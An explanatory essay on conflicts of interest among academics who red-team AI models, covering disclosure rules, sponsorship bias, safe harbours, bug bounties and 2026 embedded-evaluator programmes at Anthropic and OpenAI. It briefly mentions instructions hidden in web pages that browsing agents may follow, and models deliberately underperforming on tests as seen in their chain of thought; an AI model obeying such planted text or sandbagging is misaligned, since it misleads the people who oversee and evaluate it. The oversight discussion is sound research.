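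Secrecy can also keep findings from the company that required it. Testers under contract told Singh and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements discouraged them from speaking publicly. More surprisingly, they often chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company either, because writing about it later might then break the agreement. Singh and colleagues don't say how many testers did this or how serious the problems were. But a developer that writes a very broad agreement may get a worse test and have no way of knowing what it missed.

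One interviewee, identified as Emily, said that if she could change anything, she would make everything as open as safety allows, because now "companies get to decide what they report".

#### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have studied the effects of company sponsorship for much longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in the sponsored studies.

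| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for this result, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

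The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that those checks can't explain the difference in results. Some of the difference may arise because companies sponsor studies of products they already expect to do well. But a careful study can also be designed around a question that suits the sponsor. Red-teaming is open to the same problem because the developer usually sets the first priorities.

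The last row of the table shows that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that readers of any company-funded report should look at the findings before the summary.

The 1.27 does not apply directly to red-teaming. Testers look for harm, so the figure on harms is the most relevant, but it is also the least certain. Its interval is consistent with sponsored studies being anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results on harms.

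The amount of control also differs. A drug company often pays for an entire study and sometimes carries it out. An academic who later tests a public model with her university's money, and publishes without asking anyone, has far more freedom than a researcher on such a study, even if she once earned $4,000 from the developer. The closest match to a sponsored trial is the testing reported in the developer's own system card, because the company plans the tests, pays for them and writes the conclusions.

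### The charge of security theater

Some critics worry more that red-teaming changes nothing than that the testers are biased. Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises they studied turned up problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Reports often gave too little detail about the fixes to tell whether they were adequate. External teams often lack the power to stop a release. If red-teaming still reassures regulators, it serves as what Feffer and colleagues call security theater.

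The people Singh and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts. One security specialist called the practice "kind of a waste of time", because developers hadn't set up a process for acting on the results. David, an expert on auditing algorithms, had taken part in an exercise and couldn't tell what had changed because of it. The developers told him they might use the prompts to update their safety filters. Consultants rarely heard what a company had done about the problems they found.

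The absence of blocked releases in six cases is weaker evidence against the red-teaming than it may seem. A developer that can fix a problem or add a filter before launch doesn't need to cancel the product. The sample is also small, and the authors found their cases by searching for public reports, so they could easily have missed a model that a company quietly abandoned. They also found that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the tests were finding real faults regardless of how the companies responded.

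The critics' objection is much stronger when a company treats red-teaming as proof of safety. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody uses a red team for that purpose and that a separate measurement stage has to follow, but readers of a press release may not know this. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming isn't a complete answer to risk, and say that it needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold companies accountable for what testers discover. So OpenAI's own staff and its critics agree on more than the phrase "security theater" suggests, and seem to disagree mainly about how useful red-teaming is before anyone has set those thresholds.

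It helps to judge the company's response to a finding separately from whether the finding was biased. If a tester clearly reported a danger and the company released the model anyway, her pay didn't distort the finding. The company may have made a poor decision, or it may have had a good answer that it didn't publish.

### A study that would measure the effect

Feffer and colleagues compared published exercises, and Singh and colleagues relied on interviews and observation. Neither group measured whether testers with ties to a developer report different faults from similar testers without such ties. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a way to measure this.

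Researchers could recruit 180 qualified testers and sort them into groups of four with similar fields and experience. They would randomly assign each member of a group a different contract.

| Who pays the tester | The company reviews her public report | The company doesn't review it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 45 testers | 45 testers |
| An independent fund | 45 testers | 45 testers |

Everyone would get the same fee, hours, instructions and version of the model. Before testing began, a separate team would plant some faults in the model, for example by training it to give dangerous advice about certain medicines. Like the colleges' repeat visits in Gujarat, the planted faults would let the researchers check what the testers reported, because the researchers would already know those faults were there.

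Each tester would write a private report for the researchers, then a public one, and say whether she would release the model. Raters who didn't know her contract would count the planted faults in each report and compare the severity ratings. If testers who faced company review reported the same faults privately as everyone else but left more of them out of the public version, the review would be the likely cause. If testers paid by the developer left more faults out of the private version too, the likely cause would be the payment.

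The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose 50 percent of the independently paid testers recommended delaying the release, but only 30 percent of those paid by the developer did. With 90 testers in each group, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 25 in each group, a total close to the number who worked on GPT-4, the difference would have to be about 70 percent against 33 percent to give the same chance of detection. Paying the 180 testers in the larger study $100 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $360,000.

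Testing whether the hope of future work affects testers' findings would need a separate experiment. Researchers could fund a second round of contracts and tell half of the testers that the developer would choose who got them. To study the effect of letting the developer select testers, they could have it pick half of a team from a pool of volunteers and draw the other half by lottery.

Testers who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than usual, and a developer that knows may review their reports more generously. Early access is the hardest influence to reproduce. A developer may not want to provide an unreleased model for a study that could embarrass it, and testers working on a public model have no early access to lose.

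A cheaper project could use records that companies already have. A developer could let an outside researcher read its testers' original reports in confidence, count the faults the testers rated as serious, and check how many of those appeared in the system card. The researcher would publish the count and the reasons for the omissions, without describing any attack that still worked. This would test only the company's editing, because the records wouldn't include faults that testers decided not to mention.

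## Writing and reading a disclosure statement

Until someone runs an experiment like that, readers of a former red-teamer's paper have to judge her conflict of interest from what she discloses, normally in a short competing-interests statement near the end of the paper. *Declaration of competing interests*, guidance from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), states that declaring an interest doesn't necessarily imply bias and recommends declaring any interest when in doubt. Whether to declare a red-teaming contract often seems doubtful because the job was small, ended long ago or is covered by an NDA.

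### What journals and conferences require

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* lists consultancies among the relationships most likely to undermine a paper's credibility. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) still includes a section on disclosure. On an older version of its form, ICMJE (2020) asked for financial relationships "regardless of amount of compensation".

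NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, uses nearly the same phrase. The Association for Computing Machinery's policy (ACM, 2019) requires authors to note any support that might be viewed as influencing their work. The *Nature* journals have asked about non-financial as well as financial interests since February 2018, according to *Nature journals ask for disclosure of non-financial conflicts of interest* (The Publication Plan, 2018).

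| | Look-back period | Minimum sum | Unpaid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | 36 months, but no limit for support for the paper itself | None | Counts if it supported the paper; otherwise declare if it might seem to bias the work |
| Nature Portfolio | No fixed period | No fixed sum | Unpaid advisory posts at companies count, so access probably does too |
| NeurIPS | 36 months before submission | None | Donated hardware and cloud computing count; early access alone is unclear |
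| ACM | None stated for authors | None stated | Counts if it might be viewed as an influence |

A tester who earned $4,000 in a year is below both federal reporting thresholds, but she still has to declare the money at NeurIPS or in a journal that follows ICMJE recommendations. Funders use thresholds to identify payments large enough for the university to investigate, while journals require disclosure so that readers can decide for themselves whether a payment matters.

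The look-back period is starting to matter for the first testers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so someone whose only paid work for the company ended that month wouldn't have to declare it in a paper submitted to NeurIPS after March 2026. ICMJE's wording is stricter about support for the manuscript itself. *Author Disclosure*, the version used by the neurology journal ACNR, covers all such support "without time limit". If a paper uses prompts its author wrote as a paid tester, the contract arguably supported that paper, and she should declare it however old it is.

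The duty to disclose also applies when the study leaves out the company's model. ACNR gives the example of an article on the epidemiology of high blood pressure, whose authors should declare ties to any maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article doesn't mention that maker's drug. By the same reasoning, a doctor who writes about chatbots in hospitals should declare that she tested GPT-4, even if she studied only Google's models.

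Disclosure requirements are least clear for unpaid access. NeurIPS's question about competing interests covers "financial relationships", and free model credits are similar enough to donated cloud computing that an author should list them. Early access to a model, without a fee or credits, doesn't clearly count as a financial relationship. The author should probably declare it anyway, since access can matter more to her than a fee.

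#### Who sees the declaration, and when

NeurIPS reviewers don't know who wrote the papers they judge, and authors add their declarations only to the final version, after acceptance. A reviewer assessing a benchmark therefore wouldn't know if one of its authors worked for a company whose model ranked first. ACM wants reviewers and editors, as well as readers, to see an author's conflict of interest, and suggests a footnote on the first page. That is more useful to reviewers, but a footnote naming an employer could reveal who wrote an anonymous paper.

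Under ACM's policy, an editor who discovers an undeclared conflict during review can demand a correction or reject the paper. If the conflict is discovered after publication, ACM may retract the paper. ICMJE treats a purposeful failure to report a relationship as misconduct. An author who forgot a ten-hour job from two years ago hasn't committed misconduct by that standard, but she should ask the journal for a correction.

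### Reviewing, talks and policy advice

A tester can also have a conflict when she judges other people's work. NeurIPS requires authors and reviewers to list every affiliation from the past three years in an online profile, including part-time consulting. Its example is consulting that takes up 20 percent of someone's time, so a tester who worked 30 hours might reasonably ask the organisers whether that counts. If a former tester lists the developer, reviewers who list the same developer can't see her submissions. This part of the profile is public, so she should first check whether her NDA allows her to name the developer.

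ACM's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers cover the past two years and the coming year, so a reviewer who expects to work closely with the developer's staff in the coming year already has a conflict.

Grant panels have their own rules, but it is sensible for a tester to tell the programme officer about the paid work before reading any proposals. She might favour a project that uses her client's model or oppose one that would embarrass the client. The panel can easily give such a proposal to another reviewer.

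For a talk, a one-sentence disclosure on the first slide is enough. The slide should stay up long enough for people to read it, and the speaker should say the disclosure aloud if her recommendations concern the company.

Policy submissions need more care because officials may not know that academics do this work. An academic who advises a government on whether to require red-teaming could gain from a rule that creates more of it, even if she criticises her former client. She should declare the contract in the opening paragraph, and do the same in opinion pieces. The Publication Plan notes that Nature's policy covers reviews and commentaries as well as research articles. Springer points out in *Competing Interests* that readers may treat a review article as authoritative.

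### Statements in published papers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Two of the researchers, Hannah Rose Kirk and Paul Röttger, had red-teamed OpenAI's systems. The paper's funding section lists "research access or credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Google, HuggingFace and Cohere", a grant from Meta and computing support from Microsoft.

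That is a good disclosure in most respects. A reader can see which developers helped and what kind of help they gave, but not how much the credits were worth or whether any of the companies read the paper before publication. The author list is also worth checking, because it includes people at Meta, Cohere and Amazon's AI laboratory, and NeurIPS, for one, doesn't require authors to repeat their main employer in the declaration.

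Although OpenAI supported the study, its models did significantly worse in it than on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

The funding section doesn't mention red-teaming. Whether it should have depends on who paid for the work, when the work ended and what the venue asked for in 2024, so the absence isn't evidence that anyone left something out.

Torres (2026) wrote *A call to join a collective effort on AI evaluation* for a coalition that wants to agree on good practice in testing AI. He acknowledges that its members have "a wide variety of actual conflicts of interest". Some build AI models and some sell evaluations. Few declarations are this frank, but a reader can't connect any interest to a person, a company or a date. A list with those details would be hard to compile for a coalition that is still recruiting, but not for a paper with six authors.

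#### What to look for in two papers on GPT-4

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ten OpenAI models alongside models from Meta and the BigScience project. The researchers found that newer models avoid fewer questions but give wrong answers to many that earlier models would have avoided. José Hernández-Orallo had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The paper says that the researchers used the public API for all ten OpenAI models and names the two versions of GPT-4, so readers know that these results didn't depend on privileged access.

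The article refers readers to its online version for the competing interests, so someone with only a printout may need to look there before concluding what the authors declared.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduces ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that runs on GPT-4. Andrew White, a co-author, had connected GPT-4 to outside sources as a paid red-teamer for OpenAI. ChemCrow can search papers and check whether a chemical is for sale, and its safety tools stop it when a requested substance is on a list of chemical weapons.

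The earlier work is clearly relevant to this paper, even though the results are mixed for OpenAI. Expert chemists judged ChemCrow more accurate than GPT-4 alone, while an automated grader tended to score GPT-4 higher. Readers checking the published declaration might look for when the paid work ended, whether any of the project grew out of it, and whether OpenAI could review the manuscript.

### A worked example

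Suppose Dr Ana Brandt tests an unreleased model for a fictional developer, Larkspur AI, from January to March 2026. She works 30 hours at $100 an hour and signs an NDA. In May 2027 she and two colleagues submit a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that compares six companies' models, including Larkspur's.

Her $3,000 is below the federal thresholds, and her university may have cleared the work in a day. She still has to declare it, because she submitted the paper about 14 months after the job ended and Larkspur could gain or lose from the results. A weak statement might read:

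> One author has previously consulted for the AI industry. The authors declare no other competing interests.

Every word of this is true. But a reader can't tell whether the author advised a supplier of office chatbots ten years ago or works for the company that came first in the benchmark. A full statement would take perhaps ten minutes longer to write:

> From January to March 2026, A.B. was a paid consultant to Larkspur AI, whose Larkspur 3 model this paper evaluates. She received $3,000 for 30 hours of testing an earlier, unreleased version. She had free access to that version but received no credits or equity. A non-disclosure agreement still covers that work, and this benchmark uses no prompts or findings from it. Larkspur checked this manuscript for confidential information before submission and requested no changes. We tested the public version of Larkspur 3 and paid for access with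 a university grant. A.B. has no current contract with Larkspur but remains on its list of possible testers. The other authors have no competing interests.

The sum lets readers see that the fee was small. If Larkspur won't let her disclose the exact figure, a range such as "$1,000 to $5,000" gives nearly the same information. The sentence about the list of testers matters too, because she may be hoping for another invitation.

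The sentence on prompts deals with a problem specific to benchmarks. Brandt knows from her testing where Larkspur's model tends to fail, and she could write questions that avoid those areas or concentrate on them, even without meaning to. If she drew on that knowledge, she should disclose it in the statement and explain how in the methods section. Her colleagues could also write the questions without her.

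ICMJE limits the funding statement to direct support for the work described, so the consultancy, which didn't pay for the benchmark, doesn't belong there. ICMJE also asks authors to report any sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and any restrictions on publication. A version for a talk can be much shorter: "Larkspur AI paid me $3,000 to test a model in early 2026, and I'm still under an NDA."

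### How disclosure changes behaviour

Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and may make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could study the jar up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Half of the people advised by the second group were told about this incentive.

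| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning gives them moral permission to be biased.

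An academic may not react like this. The advisers played a short game with strangers, while an academic who writes a benchmark has a reputation to protect, and other researchers can rerun her tests if she publishes the questions. The experiment is most relevant when nobody can check the advice, as in a private briefing on whether a model is safe to release.

Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. An academic invited to red-team has the same choice, so knowing she will have to write a full statement might lead her to refuse the contract or ask for better terms. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced biased advice when recipients could also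 punish the adviser.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the audience. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. An official who hears a declaration at a meeting may therefore be better off waiting a day before acting on the advice.

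The evidence on whether disclosures change how readers judge papers is mixed. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors descriptions of invented drug trials and found that they trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous. A tester who declares a small fee might understandably worry about the same reaction. But John and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers at a medical journal the authors' declarations and withheld them from others, and the two groups rated the papers about equally. Medical reviewers may be so used to declarations that they ignore them, or they may have judged that these didn't matter. Either way, an editor shouldn't assume that people will use a disclosure statement just because they receive it.

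### FrontierMath and the people who weren't told

A disclosure can also come too late for the people who most need it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create it. Epoch didn't mention at first that OpenAI had funded the work.

Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. In January 2025 a contractor for the project complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't known OpenAI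 would have access that other companies lacked. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted that the institute had made a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company wouldn't train on the problems, and was holding back a separate set of problems to check this.

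None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. A company also has legitimate reasons to pay for a hard benchmark, which is expensive to make and which its own researchers need. But the mathematicians had to decide before any paper existed whether to write problems, so an acknowledgement published in December came too late to help them. It was more useful to readers, though anyone who read the paper in its first six weeks had no reason to ask who could see the answers.

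Brandt would face the same issue if she recruited colleagues to write questions for her benchmark. When she invites them, she should tell them about her work for Larkspur, who will own the questions, and which companies will see the answers. If a contract forbids this, she should not recruit anyone until the restriction ends.

### When an NDA hides the engagement

An author whose NDA forbids her to name the client should first ask the company, in writing, to approve one specific disclosure sentence. A company that refused before the model's release may well agree afterwards, because the model is no longer secret.

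If it still refuses, she could try a general statement: "Within the past three years, one author had a paid, confidential contract with a developer whose model this paper evaluates." This reveals the conflict without identifying the client if the paper benchmarks six companies' models. If the paper studies only one company's model, the statement identifies the client, and she would need legal advice before using it.

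ICMJE allows journals to require authors to confidentially share their agreements with study sponsors, and an editor could ask to see an NDA in the same way. The author may not be free to comply. The researcher contract that OpenAI has published permits disclosures required by law, but that doesn't cover a journal's request.

Dropping the company's model from the study doesn't help much, because the rules cover any company broadly relevant to the work. Taking her name off the paper would be worse, since it would hide her part in the research as well as her contract. If she can't find wording that satisfies both the contract and the journal, she shouldn't submit the paper there, and she certainly shouldn't tick "no competing interests". Neither ICMJE's nor ACM's guidance makes an exception for authors who have promised a company confidentiality.

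### A checklist for editors and readers

Editors can settle most of these points with one email to the authors:

- Ask specifically about red-teaming, model evaluation and free credits, because some authors won't think of a short testing job as consulting.
- Ask for the company, the dates, the sum or a band, and any continuing tie.
- Find out whether a company reviewed the manuscript, and what it asked the authors to change.
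- For a benchmark, ask who funded it, who has seen the answers, and whether contributors knew both facts before they started.
- Give the declaration to the reviewers if the journal's system allows it, and ask them which results it could affect.
- If an NDA hides the client, ask the author to get permission for a short statement. If the company refuses, decide whether a general declaration gives readers enough to judge the paper, and decline the paper if it doesn't.

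Readers have less power to ask, but they can check a few things themselves:

- Read the declaration in the publisher's online version, along with the funding section and the authors' employers.
- Search for the authors' names in the system cards of the models they tested. OpenAI has named many of its testers in some cards but not all of them, so finding nothing there proves little.
- Compare the dates with the journal's look-back period before treating an unmentioned contract as an omission.
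- Check whether the authors used the public version of the model and published their questions, because then somebody without a contract can repeat the test.
- If a statement mentions a confidential client, assume that it could be any of the companies in the study, and give more weight to the results that other researchers have reproduced.

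## Choosing a more independent arrangement

An academic who doesn't want to explain a developer's fee in every paper can look for a different arrangement. Several let outsiders test commercial AI with less dependence on the developer, though most have a drawback, often more limited access. Academics can assess each arrangement by asking who selects the testers, who pays, what access the testers get, who controls publication, and what legal protection the testers have.

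| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consultancy | Developer | Developer | Unreleased model, on the developer's terms | Developer, through an NDA and publication review | The contract |
| Independent testing of a released product | The researcher herself | University or research grant | What any customer gets | Researcher | None by default; a safe harbour if the company offers one |
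| Company access programme | Company, from applicants | Company gives access or credits; the university usually pays the salary | Released models, sometimes early ones | Depends on the programme | The programme's terms |
| Bug bounty | Usually open to anyone who follows the rules | Company, for valid reports only | Mostly released products | Researcher, usually after the company has had time for a fix | Safe harbour within the rules |
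| Public event | Organisers, or whoever turns up | Sponsors; participants are mostly volunteers | Several models for a short session | Organisers and participating companies | Permission for the event |
| Third-party assessor | Company picks the organisation, which picks its staff | Company or donors | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Assessor, after company review | The contract |
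| Embedded evaluator | Company picks the organisation and may vet its staff | Company or donors | Internal systems, to very different degrees | Evaluator, subject to redactions or company approval | The contract |
| Government institute | The institute | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to provide | The institute, within its agreement | The agreement |
| Pooled or public fund | The fund | Developers jointly, donors or taxpayers | What the company agrees to provide | Depends on the fund's contract | Depends on the fund's contract |

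Terms vary a lot within each row, but the developer of an unreleased model decides whether outsiders can see it, no matter who pays them.

### Testing released products under a safe harbour

The most independent option is to test a product that is already on the market. The researcher needs no invitation and signs no NDA. She chooses her own questions and publishes when she is ready.

An independent researcher's main problem is the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading developers' terms prohibit independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who asks a chatbot for extremist propaganda to see whether it complies may be breaking the same rule as someone who wants the propaganda. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

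A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test its systems in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into a legal part (no lawsuits) and a technical part (no suspensions). Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still close their account halfway through an experiment.

The technical part is harder for the company, because it can't easily tell a researcher's prompts from a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account. Alternatively, the company could give researchers a transparent way to appeal after a suspension. A university could vet its own staff quickly, but an appeal would also be open to people who don't belong to one.

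Without these protections, researchers may choose tamer projects. Longpre and colleagues describe people who test milder attacks, or stick to text because offensive pictures would attract more attention, and who share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and the people most likely to join such discussions are those who have had trouble, so the observations don't show how common the problem is.

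*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, proposed that people who find flaws use a standard report form, that companies run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be useful for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

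A company's promise can't protect a researcher from prosecutors or from other people's lawsuits. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research concerns security flaws. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to include tests for other unwanted behaviour, so the policy may not cover someone who studies stereotypes.

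Testing after release also has scientific drawbacks. The researcher often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The company may change or withdraw the model during the study. By the time she finds a fault, customers may have been exposed to it for months.

### Access programmes and bug bounties

Some companies give selected researchers free credits or early access. These programmes are a reasonable choice for someone whose grant can't cover the cost, but the company still picks the researchers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improves an applicant's chances, and say that people without connections may never hear back. They acknowledge that a backlog of applications could partly explain this.

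An academic should check a programme's confidentiality terms before applying. Early access usually comes with restrictions on publishing, as it did for members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, but credits for a public model can come without them.

A bug bounty pays people who report valid flaws. On its bounty page, OpenAI has promised to give safe harbour to vulnerability research that follows its guidelines and to credit the first person to report a unique flaw. OpenAI alone decides a flaw's priority and the reward, but it promises to explain in detail when it downgrades a report.

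Bounties used to be mainly for ordinary software faults. OpenAI now has a separate bounty for safety problems. SecurityBrief UK links it to the spread of AI agents that browse the web and take actions. Someone can hide instructions in a web page, for example, and an agent that reads the page may follow them.

The confidentiality terms are less restrictive than a consultant's. OpenAI asks people not to disclose the details of a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. A fix can take much longer, so an academic with a conference deadline should ask when to expect one.

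A bounty's payment depends on the result. OpenAI promises never to pay the organisations that assess its models on that basis, for good reason, but it matters less when the company can reproduce the flaw itself. The larger drawback is that nobody gets a bounty for showing that a model behaves well or for measuring how often it fails. Bounties therefore suit a researcher with one clever attack but not the study of bias, where each picture may be harmless and the problem appears only across a thousand of them.

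### Public red-teaming events

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested chatbots from eight developers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Developers have little say in who tests their chatbots at events like this, and the testers include people a company wouldn't think to invite.

Sessions at red-teaming events are short, which favours quick attacks over careful ones, and the organisers set the challenges. The events also need the developers' cooperation, so a company that dislikes the plan can decline to take part. They are poorly suited to testing for chemical-weapons risks, because a crowd might find something that nobody should publish.

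An academic may gain more from a red-teaming event by helping to design it than by taking part as an attacker. She could write the challenges and analyse the results, provided the organisers agree beforehand to give her every conversation, including the failed attacks.

### Third-party assessors

An academic can also work with an organisation that evaluates models under its own name. These organisations tend to get better access than individual consultants. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biosafety organisations test the model with and without its safeguards. Several other organisations could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming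 on a test.

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI says that it recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Individual red-teamers, such as the DALL-E 2 testers who advised against generating faces, rarely get a public account of how their advice was handled.

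Some assessors decline OpenAI's pay, but they still sign its NDAs and need its approval to publish. METR, a non-profit, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does receive other support from them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement on METR's website that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and compute credits. Most of METR's money comes from elsewhere, and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

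An organisation funded by donors does not need the developer's fee, but it depends on its donors. A donor who gives because he fears an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming report, just as a developer might prefer a reassuring one. An academic who joins such an organisation should say who funds it.

Donated money also does not guarantee access. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested GPT-4 without having the final version or retraining the model itself. It said it would need to test the final version and do its own retraining before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities.

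Small organisations also have to protect the companies' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model will understandably ask about the incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The arrangement changed most in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training and ask the engineers about it, whereas a red-teamer sees only what the model does.

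#### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years.

The choice of Accenture was awkward because Anthropic pays for its work and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already ran a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. The signatories include José Hernández-Orallo, who tested GPT-4, and Miles Brundage, who defended the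 release of DALL-E 2 while at OpenAI.

METR has much better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes how this works. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction. METR can object in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

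Other evaluators get less access and freedom than METR, which is at the third of Anthropic's three levels. At the first level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This gives an evaluator a chance to get better terms, but also a reason to keep the company happy in the meantime.

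These rights allowed METR to publish a disagreement with Anthropic in its first results, which an individual consultant could rarely do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

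The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they can learn from most system cards, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence.

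#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agreed on separate terms with each, and one of them has given the most detailed account.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the project. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Labenz had no such route when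 he was on the GPT-4 red team, and he lost his place after he approached a board member.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. METR will set its own priorities within one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

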